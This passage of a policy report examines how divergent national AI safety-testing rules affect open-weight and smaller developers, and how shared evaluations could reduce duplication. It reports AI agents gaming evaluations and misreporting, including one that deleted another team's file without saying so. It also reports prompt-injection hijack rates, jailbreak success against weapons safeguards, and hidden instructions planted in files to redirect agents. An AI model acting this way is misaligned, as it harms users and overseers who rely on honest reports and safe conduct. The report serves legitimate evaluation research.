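The comparison is limited because Muse Glimmer is fairly small. By the formula given earlier, it would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so its release is weak evidence of how Meta would treat a frontier model. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3. If either model is above the threshold, publishing it in Europe would subject Meta to the full testing duties.

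#### Tencent

Tencent (2025) excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea from its Hunyuan Image 3.0 licence. Its HunyuanVideo licence had already excluded them in December 2024, before the EU's duties for model providers and South Korea's AI law took effect. Tencent may have expected those laws to cause trouble. Privacy and copyright are more plausible regulatory reasons than testing, although this is uncertain, because Britain has no comparable testing law and an image or video generator is unlikely to need an evaluation for cyberattacks or weapons.

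In April 2026, Tencent released a preview of its Hy3 language model under its own community licence. The full version followed under Apache 2.0 (Tencent, *Hy3*). VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reported that the change removed geographical restrictions that had held back adoption. On the model's discussion page, Europeans thanked the company for listening to their complaints. The new licence does not change the terms of Tencent's older models.

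Tencent had become more interested in foreign customers in the meantime, while European and South Korean rules had not loosened. South Korea's law had taken effect in January 2026. Tencent now sells access to Hy3 worldwide, including through a partner in South Korea, and free weights help attract developers who may later pay for hosting.

The model's design also keeps the regulatory cost down. Hy3 has 295 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token, so its training would reach the systemic-risk threshold only at about 79 trillion tokens. Tencent may also qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, although its paid services make this less certain. Under the entry condition, expected profit had risen and the regulatory cost was probably low.

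The two companies' exclusions are weak evidence that testing rules keep models out of Europe, but stronger evidence that legal uncertainty can. They also suggest that a company may accept that uncertainty once it has a commercial reason.

### Why a licence does not keep the weights out

A licence gives people permission to use a model. Refusing that permission to Europeans does not stop the file from reaching them.

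The platform hosting a model's weights can add a barrier. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that the Llama 3.2 multimodal pages on Hugging Face carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. But users in the EU can disguise their location or get the file from someone who downloaded it elsewhere. Anyone who has the weights can upload them under a new name, and others can modify the copies. Hy3's licence permits copying, and a copy of its weights soon appeared outside Tencent's page. Copies of a restricted model spread in the same way, although a platform may delete them if the developer complains.

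The exclusion mainly affects people who try to obey it. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, a user in the EU, asked whether he could publish videos he had made with HunyuanVideo or should avoid the model. A company with a legal department would probably choose another model, while a criminal who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to care about the licence.

Not offering a model in the EU can leave Europeans exposed to much of the model's risk with little of the testing. The developer has less reason to evaluate the model under European rules, but people in the EU can still use it or be harmed by someone elsewhere who uses it.

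The exclusion can also shift legal duties to a smaller firm. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another firm sells a product there that contains the model, that firm counts as the model's provider. It would need documentation that perhaps only the original developer has, and it would be breaking the licence. Meta's terms, however, allow companies outside the EU to sell such products to Europeans, so Meta probably remains the provider.

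### California's law in other states

California's SB 53 has instead spread through other states' legislatures, with New York and Illinois later passing laws that have much the same definitions and thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* traces SB 53's mix of company-designed practices and public checks to the earlier California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

This is a de jure effect, since legislatures copied a law. Siegmann and Anderljung give one reason governments do this. When companies already follow a rule because of another jurisdiction, a similar rule adds little to their costs and meets less resistance. A large developer that has written a safety framework for California can send much the same document to New York.

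California's influence depends on both its large market and the companies based there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, so a California law was bound to affect how they worked. A state with as many consumers but no AI laboratories might have had less influence.

The result also differs from the usual Brussels effect, in which the strictest rules spread. New York moved closer to California's rules by dropping its stricter requirement for third-party scrutiny. The remaining rules resembled what large companies already did, so those companies' practices had to some extent shaped the law before it spread.

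Illinois is a partial exception. It kept California's definitions but made its own law stricter by adding an annual audit. If large developers publish the audit results or use the same auditor's work elsewhere, Illinois could influence practice in much larger markets. The audits do not begin until 2028, so there is no evidence of this yet.

The spread of these laws to three states has been a fairly small burden for small developers. Nearly all of them are below the compute threshold, and the definitions are so similar that a developer who has checked one state's law can mostly tell whether the other two apply. Three states with different thresholds would have created much more work.

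### Standards that spread without a large market

Britain is the clearest example of a country influencing a developer without having a large market. Its market is much smaller than the EU's, yet OpenAI voluntarily fixed the weaknesses that the AI Security Institute found in GPT-5. The institute could offer skilled testers and information about national security threats. In Bradford's terms, Britain had regulatory capacity without a large market or strict rules.

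Companies may also cooperate because they want good relations with the British government, or because they hope voluntary testing will make compulsory testing less likely. These pressures do not depend on how many people in Britain buy the product. Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, can spread with even less pressure, because a laboratory anywhere can save time by using it.

Some developers adopted safety procedures before any law required them. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, more than two years before California's law took effect. Z.AI is not on the EU's list of signatories, but it helped write a risk framework for open models and reviewed GLM-5.3's security before releasing the weights. Concern about misuse, reputation and possible future laws could all have motivated these developers, so neither case shows that a developer would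 pay for expensive tests with nothing to gain.

The evidence for very small countries is weaker. Singapore's joint tests of AI agents with South Korea show that a small country can help develop methods, but not that developers have adopted those methods for their own releases. A method that is free, useful and easy to run could spread from a country of any size. But a developer with few customers in a country can avoid a compulsory local test by leaving that market.

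## Safety testing in smaller laboratories

A developer that stays in a market with testing rules still has to decide how much testing to do. Much of the public evidence about smaller developers comes from outsiders who examined their models after release. The results vary greatly between models but do not closely follow company size. No study has shown that differing national rules cause the variation.

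### Four responses to differing rules

A smaller developer that faces several sets of rules could:

- test to the strictest of them and use the results everywhere;
- write the documents that each authority wants without improving its tests;
- keep its models below the legal thresholds;
- release its models without testing them for dangerous capabilities.

A company could also combine these, for instance by keeping most of its models small and testing only the largest.

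A developer that tests to the strictest rules should have one set of results, dated before release, that covers every harm its regulators ask about. The best evidence that it does so would be a test it added because one country required it and then also ran on models for other countries.

Comparing the safety documents for two successive models from the same company can help distinguish better testing from better paperwork. If the second document is longer but describes the same tests, token budgets and limits, the new rules have probably changed only the writing. It also helps to check whether the company tested the model before or after adding safety measures. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies must test for dangerous capabilities before they add these measures, then test whether the measures work. A company that reports only the later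 test may have shown little more than that its model refuses to answer.

A published safety policy is also weak evidence of testing, since it describes what a company plans to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies in August 2025, including the smaller laboratories Magic and Cohere.

If developers were deliberately staying below a threshold, we would expect to find more models just under it than just over it. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, researchers could count the models trained with 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁵ operations and those trained with 1 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, since both bands span a factor of 1.25. Suppose each band would have held 8 models without the law, and researchers found 12 in the lower band and 4 in the upper (invented figures). That would suggest about four developers had limited training to stay below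 the threshold.

This check would be unreliable because outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by more than 25%. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used an estimated 58% of the EU's threshold, but chips are expensive, so Moonshot would have wanted to use fewer of them regardless of the threshold. Internal planning documents from before the training run would be much better evidence.

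Releasing a model without testing it is the hardest response to prove, because a developer may have run tests without publishing the results. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the document DeepSeek published with its V3.2 model did not mention any safety evaluations. The article acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run some privately, and that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Testimony from employees or records demanded by a regulator could settle such a case, and the EU's information requests of August 2026 may produce such records.

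### Tests of models released in 2026

One researcher told Axios that evaluators of closed models have to stay on good terms with the companies, and blamed this for short testing periods and limited access (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Outsiders can test open models without such cooperation, and they have produced a fair amount of evidence on open models from firms outside the largest laboratories, nearly all of it about hacking.

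| Release | Developer | Dangerous abilities examined | Who examined them | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | Cyberattacks, biology | AISI and CAISI (cyber); the nonprofit SaferAI (both) | After release in June |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | Cyberattacks | Z.AI; later Epoch AI | Z.AI before release in August; Epoch in October |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Cyberattacks | AISI | July, after release |
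| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Cyberattacks | AISI and CAISI together | July, after release |
| Security-focused open models | Cisco | Cybersecurity skills | Cisco | July |

Cyber tests are relatively easy for outsiders to run because a computer can mark most of them, while biology tests need specialists. A developer could not use the published results to meet the strictest rules, because the results contain almost nothing on the other harms that the EU covers, such as manipulation. Most of the results also appeared too late to change the release.

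The testers did not share a standard. AISI used its own tasks and simulated networks, and Cisco built a benchmark because it had no better way to measure its models, according to Axios. Z.AI does have the risk framework it helped write.

GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on it. The GLM-5.2 result is worrying, but it does not show that Z.AI skipped testing. Z.AI may have known how the model behaved and decided that refusals had little value in an open model.

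Several developers in this part of the market seem small but have large or wealthy owners. DeepSeek has a modest staff, but it grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed it. The teams behind Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan and Xiaomi's MiMo models belong to some of China's largest technology companies, and Cisco is a major network equipment company. Under the American laws, even a small team inside such a company could count as a large developer. Z.AI and Moonshot are closer to the mid-sized laboratories for which the cost of testing is a serious concern.

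### How safety rankings treat smaller companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades leading AI companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public information and the companies' own answers. The grades covered six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

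NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Anthropic ranked first in a safety index with a C+, and that no company received an A in any area. Meta ranked fourth, xAI seventh and Mistral, which was included for the first time, last. The three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, all publish weights and ranked in the bottom half. The article gives two different ranks for DeepSeek, so its order for that half is unreliable.

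Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. The objection is partly fair, because some safety practices work only for hosted models, but Mistral could still publish its risk assessments and limits. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted the company many times but received no answer to their survey.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer the survey either, so their grades depended more on what they had published. Two of the four companies have enough staff to complete a survey.

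Mistral ranked last even though it is French and has signed the EU's Code of Practice in full, which is some evidence against the idea that the strictest law produces the best safety record. However, the index also grades things that the Act does not require, such as plans for controlling AI that reaches human-level intelligence, and all nine companies did poorly on this.

The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary technical standards, gave Chinese firms better baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. Companies everywhere still fell short of the standard in the EU Code, particularly on independent oversight and measurable thresholds. This suggests that firms tend to do what the law specifically requires and not much more.

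Large companies' documents can be just as hard to compare. In spring 2026, VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* examined what four of them had disclosed about prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in something an AI system reads. Anthropic published 244 pages, with results for four kinds of agent use. OpenAI reported results for one, Google moved the subject to a separate document, and Meta published no safety document for its closed model. Anthropic reported that attackers had hijacked its newest model in a browser 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. The other three gave no comparable figure, so the company that disclosed the most seemed to have the worst problem. A small laboratory that needs customers might reasonably conclude that publishing bad results is a mistake.

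### Gray Swan's tests of open and closed models

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, ranks models by testing them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, each on a single model. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Gray Swan does not run every benchmark on every model. The benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models, while the one on cheating covers 20.

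In the weapons tests, attackers try to get dangerous help from a model in one message or over a conversation, and the score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of chemical and 2.9% of biological attempts succeeded. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

Even 1.4% is a substantial risk if the attacker is patient. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

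1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can block an account long before the fiftieth attempt. The same score would be more serious for an open-weight model because its developer cannot block anyone.

The test for cheating, or reward hacking, measures how often an agent gets a good result by a method it should not use. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

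The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, iAfrica reports. But xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed models, cheated even more often, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

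The gap between open and closed models was clearer in the prompt injection test. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures look worse than the weapons scores partly because the test allowed more attempts. If all 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 17% of the time against Nemotron and about 0.2% of the time against Argon.

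Nemotron was also the easiest model to break by hand. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. They succeeded in 11.4% of attempts on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model.

Safety can vary widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Flash in 62.8%, although Google had the same money, staff and legal duties for all three. Google also had the best score on prompt injection and the worst on cheating, so a buyer who looked at only one benchmark could easily be misled.

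Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, which cover subjects such as cybersecurity, data protection and bias. Gray Swan (2026) states that it funds its public evaluations itself, has full control over the findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia's poor score on prompt injection is some evidence of Gray Swan's independence, although Gray Swan lists that benchmark separately from those 12. Gray Swan also carries out private evaluations for AI laboratories and sells software that protects models from attack, so it could gain customers from finding weaknesses. However, governments take its work seriously, and NIST reports that CAISI and AISI published research with the company based on an earlier contest.

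The tracker is better evidence about open models than about small developers. Nvidia, whose open model did worst on prompt injection, is one of the richest companies in the world. The scores also measure how a model behaves, so a poor score doesn't prove that the developer skipped testing. The developer may have found the weakness before release and published the model anyway.

### Testing by firms that use other companies' models

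Some firms that host or adapt open models test them without being model providers under the EU's rules. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, compared leading open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8 on five aspects of safety. On two benchmarks, some models gave an acceptable final answer but included a secret or forbidden material in their written reasoning. Ordinary benchmarks score only the final answer, so these models would pass. A hosting firm that shows customers the reasoning, or stores it in logs, could therefore leak information despite a good test score.

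Ubicloud used Anthropic's coding tool with Opus 4.8 to run and write the study, so the baseline model also helped produce the results. Even so, the study found a risk that matters specifically to hosting firms, and the original developer might never have looked for it.

Free tools are making safety testing cheaper. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of risk definitions, tests and methods of further training for open models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft and an industry alliance, and anyone can download it. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the same risk definitions into a public safety index. Its tests include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

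A firm with three engineers could use these tools to compare candidate models or to check whether its fine-tuning had weakened a model's safeguards. However, the bench focuses on the risks of ordinary business use and does not replace specialist tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Why testing might be thin

A small laboratory may publish little about safety because it lacks money or staff, is exempt, or has decided that testing and disclosure are bad for business. It might also have spent the time it would have used for tests on complying with differing national rules. No published study has separated these causes, but each should leave a different pattern.

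| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Lack of money or staff | Among firms under the same rules, richer ones test more; free tools lead poorer ones to test more |
| Exemption | Testing increases sharply just above a legal threshold |
| Business strategy | Firms with similar budgets and duties differ widely, and publish good results more readily than bad ones |
| Differing rules | Firms cut back on useful tests after entering a country with different requirements |
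| No agreed method | Even willing and well-funded firms run different tests |

The lack of settled testing methods may explain why Cisco built its own benchmark and why the four large companies' disclosures don't match. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models, and notes that most AI risk standards predate them. This problem would affect small laboratories more because they have fewer people to develop their own methods.

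Lack of money is a plausible reason for weak safety results at laboratories the size of Z.AI or Moonshot, but it can't explain weak results at Nvidia, xAI or Google, or why Meta published no safety document for a closed model in the spring. Those four companies could afford the work, so strategy or haste is a more likely reason.

Some evidence also suggests that differing rules are not the main cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies by August 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not yet kept the promise. Differences between national laws can hardly explain this, because all twenty had accepted the same commitment. A simpler explanation is that the commitment was voluntary and there was no penalty for breaking it.

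### Comparing firms under the same rules

Chinese developers work under the same national rules, so comparing them gives a rough check on how much size matters. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracked risk scores for several families of models over a year. For DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen, the scores for hacking, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan models became steadily riskier in biology. Tencent is far larger than DeepSeek or MiniMax but comparable in size to Alibaba, so neither size nor Chinese law explains this pattern well.

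American developers differed in a similar way. The GPT and Claude families had low risk scores throughout, while xAI's Grok became much riskier on loss of control. These scores again measure the models, and a score can rise because a model has become more capable while its safeguards stayed the same. The post found this was common among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. These models were much more capable than others but about equally safe.

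To isolate the effect of differing rules, researchers would need two groups of similar developers, one that enters a second jurisdiction with different tests and one that stays in a single jurisdiction. They could then calculate

effect = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀),

where *M* is the average number of dangerous abilities tested by the developers that enter the second jurisdiction, *S* is the average for those that stay, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the move. Suppose *M* rises from 4 to 5 while *S* rises from 4 to 6 (invented figures). The effect is 1 − 2 = −1, which would suggest that the second set of rules had displaced one useful test.

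Such a study would be difficult because there are few mid-sized laboratories, and those that expand abroad are probably growing faster than the rest. The American laws that take effect in January 2027 won't help much, since New York and Illinois require nearly the same things as California. Researchers would have a better opportunity if a country introduced a compulsory test that differed substantially from the EU's and applied it to developers already selling in that country.

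A survey of small developers would be quicker. The most useful question would be which tests they had considered and then dropped, followed by what each would have cost and whether a foreign rule had influenced the decision. Researchers would have to check the answers against budgets and dates, because a company may prefer to blame regulation rather than its own priorities. They might also struggle to get answers, as the Future of Life Institute did with four of its nine companies. For now there are only scattered remarks, such as Mistral's reply to AFP. In the version NDTV carried, Mistral complained about how the index measures companies and did not mention cost or conflicting laws.

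## Ways to make one test count in several countries

The most practical way to reduce repeated testing is a common evidence file. Authorities in several countries would agree to read the same report, and each would still decide what to do about the model. Developers would save more if authorities accepted foreign test results outright, but testers in different countries still get different scores from the same model. Technical standards, free test suites and public funding could make the evidence cheaper to produce. One national law in the United States would probably save most small developers little.

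### A common evidence file

In the opinion piece *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) describes a team writing its first report under the EU's Code of Practice. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, every other country will write its own template, and the team may have to prepare five packages. If every report instead includes a standard summary, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra can read it and decide whether the evaluation meets its own requirements.

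Christoph's summary would state:

- the version of the model;
- who tested it and how much access they had;
- how they tried to get the best performance out of it;
- the statistical methods they used;
- the harms they covered and the known limitations.

This would mainly save paperwork. In the earlier invented example, a developer that could reuse 80% of its tests paid $2.8 million to comply in five jurisdictions. If a common file halved the paperwork in four of them, the bill would fall by $0.4 million. It would fall further if authorities that understood the existing tests stopped asking for new ones, but the proposal doesn't require them to.

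Some governments may not want to rely on foreign tests. Christoph expects countries that want to build their own AI to prefer domestic testing, even if it costs more, because it develops local expertise. Authorities would also have to agree on what to leave out of the file. Canada's AI safety institute recommends openness about aims and methods but not about dangerous datasets or ways around safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

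### What happened when countries tested the same model

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has run three joint tests, which are the best evidence on how far countries can rely on each other's results. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). In its pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers ran Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. One contained school maths problems, and another contained questions about short texts, including unanswerable ones to test whether the model would invent an answer. The testers marked the answers about the texts with an F1 score, which falls if the model leaves out part of the right answer or adds something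 wrong.

| Testers | Maths, % correct | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after correction | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three teams gave the model eight worked maths examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams compared their code and logs and traced the differences in scores to how their software picked out the final answer and how long it let the model reason.

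In the reading test, the teams deliberately chose different prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined a detailed set of instructions, while the other teams gave basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, a gap far larger than the reported margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points.

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested the open-weight models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that the members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. An AI model marked the answers, and people who knew each language marked them again. The human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

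The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The disagreements arose most often when the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. These results are only indicative, because most languages had few human markers and the analysis used a single run.

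Some answers were also hard to mark because laws differ between countries. Canadian testers, who assessed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about copying the poem did not test for copyright violations there.

The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks. Some asked the agent directly to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others made a harmless request that led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.

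UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* tested two agents on about 1,500 fraud and leakage tasks in nine languages. One behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers in about 23% of cases, and a second in about 28%.

For the hacking part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on common settings, then changed them one at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Doubling the token budget to 5 million added almost no successes, although AISI warns that more capable models might benefit. The agents ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may be too low.

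The two published accounts of this exercise contradict each other on one result. Seah and colleagues report that making the output more random lowered the score of the model they call E, while UK AISI's summary attributes the drop to model F. A regulator would need the original logs to resolve such a contradiction, which is a good reason to include them in an evidence file.

### What the testers agree on

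In early 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. Evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they start;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as finding a model's best or its typical performance;
- check the quality of their results even when money is short;
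- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and whether they apply outside the test;
- consider different languages and cultures.

In February, NIST called this consensus "preliminary". The members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, what information to share or what evaluators should prioritise. The first two gaps directly affect a common evidence file, and the third matters most to testers with little money.

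The network finished its first practical guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the settings and whether safeguards were on, and keep full logs of the answers and the marking. They should also record which company hosted the model, because hosts may run the same model differently, for example in a compressed form. This is particularly useful for open-weight models, which many companies can host.

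The guide also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test. With a benchmark of 200 questions, that might leave 50. If a model got half of them right, the standard error would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points either way. A small developer may therefore need a larger benchmark than it expected, or several runs of each question.

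The guide covers tests that a computer can mark, mostly of a model's capabilities. It leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of the detail on testing agents. Regulators would need several of these kinds of test to judge a frontier model. The network plans to work on agents next.

### Mutual recognition

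Under mutual recognition, two authorities could agree to accept each other's test results or each other's evaluators. If they recognised results, the EU's AI Office might accept a test a developer had run for the South Korean ministry. If they recognised evaluators, the AI Office would accept a Korean laboratory as competent, but it would test the model against European requirements.

Recognition of results would save more, reducing the developer's bill from $2.8 million to $2 million in the example with five jurisdictions. But if the authorities had set a limit of 80 points on the pilot's reading test, the American testers would have put the model above it and the British testers below it. A developer could then choose the country whose method gave the more convenient result. Before recognizing each other's results, the authorities would have to agree on a protocol, including how hard testers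 should try to get the best performance from a model.

They could also rerun part of a foreign test. With 300 of the maths questions and a true score of 96%, the standard error is

√(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 points. This would easily have exposed Singapore's original error of more than 6 points. Spot checks work less well on long, expensive tests. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). A second tester who saw one success in ten could not conclude that AISI was wrong.

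Recognizing another country's evaluators requires less trust in its rules. The developer might still need different tests for each country, but it could hire one firm that already knew the model. A European laboratory could also hire from a larger pool of evaluators. Christoph suggests starting from AEF-1, a standard by the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. He wants the EU to add a simple accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

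Either type of agreement works best between authorities that require similar things, which the EU, California and China do not.

### Technical standards

A technical standard would give laboratories in different countries the same instructions for a test, as existing standards do for electric kettles. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A small developer would no longer need to work out for itself what counts as an adequate test.

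The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working mainly on high-risk systems, so their standards will help a downstream firm that sells recruitment software more than a laboratory that trains models. In February 2026, Christoph reported that the two bodies aimed to publish the standards by late 2026. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice serves in place of such standards. Researchers at RAND have proposed an EU task force to write evaluation standards for these models, with portability as one of its four criteria.

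The international bodies ISO and IEC have published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies can use a certificate for it in many countries, but the certificate covers their procedures and doesn't show whether a particular model can help with a cyberattack.

Standards bodies usually work slowly, and AI tests become outdated quickly. NIST has a "Zero Draft" project to speed up the process, according to *A five-step roadmap*. Large companies are also likely to have more influence over standards, because they can send specialists to years of committee meetings, while a laboratory with 30 employees probably can't. Governments have their own interests too. In its February statement on the network, NIST said the American centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

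### Free shared tests

Several free tools already let developers in different countries run the same tests.

| Tool | Maker | What a small developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI | Software for running tests and keeping logs, with many public benchmarks included |
| Moonshot | Singapore's AI Verify Foundation | Similar software, with the translated prompts from the network's second joint test |
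| AILuminate | MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium | A safety benchmark covering 12 categories of hazard |
| Model Risk Bench | Nvidia, Microsoft and industry partners | Risk definitions, tests and training methods for reducing the risks |

In its pilot, the network used both Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI) to work on making them compatible. A laboratory that wants to check its safeguards in Korean or Kiswahili can now reuse prompts that government institutes have translated and checked. Producing these prompts alone would be expensive.

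These tools save on software and test design but not on computing or staff. Public test questions can also end up in training data, and an outside tester has to run private ones.

The makers of a free test also influence which risks people measure. Nvidia makes open-weight models and sells the chips they run on. The other contributors to Model Risk Bench include Cisco, Scale AI and Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The industry alliance behind the tool moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, in September, which may reduce Nvidia's control. Artificial Analysis's public safety index uses risk definitions written by Nvidia and Microsoft, so their view of which risks matter could spread to buyers who have never used the tool. A regulator could add its own tests for harms the tool does not cover, such as help with biological weapons.

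### Publicly paid testing

Free software doesn't help a developer that has nobody to run it. A government could also provide staff, or give small developers money to hire an evaluator. The results would be useful abroad if the testers wrote them up in a common format.

In a related programme for high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a new system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Small European firms and start-ups have priority. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) gives several reasons why these firms may not take part. Completing the programme does not create a legal presumption that the system complies, whereas following a harmonised standard does. The authority cannot relax the rules during the test, and companies may worry about keeping their information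 confidential.

Ahern also warns that national sandboxes could interpret the same law differently, which would encourage firms to look for the most lenient sandbox. This would bring back fragmentation even under a single set of rules. Financial regulators' experience over about a decade also suggests that sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the firms they admit, while general advice can reach far more small firms.

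Shortages of staff and money would also limit public testing of general-purpose models, as they already limit the existing institutes. The US Congress could change this for the American testing centre. A House draft from June 2026 would have given the centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is about ten times its present annual budget. The extra money would help small developers only if the centre reserved some of its time for them.

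### One American law in place of several

Supporters of a national AI law want Congress to override state AI laws, a step called preemption. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation. Critics reply that a national law could weaken stronger state protections. The Senate rejected one broad preemption proposal 99 to 1.

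The main proposals differ in how much state law they would override.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main duties | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Blackburn's draft, March | Audits of high-risk systems for political bias | Overrides them where they conflict | Draft |
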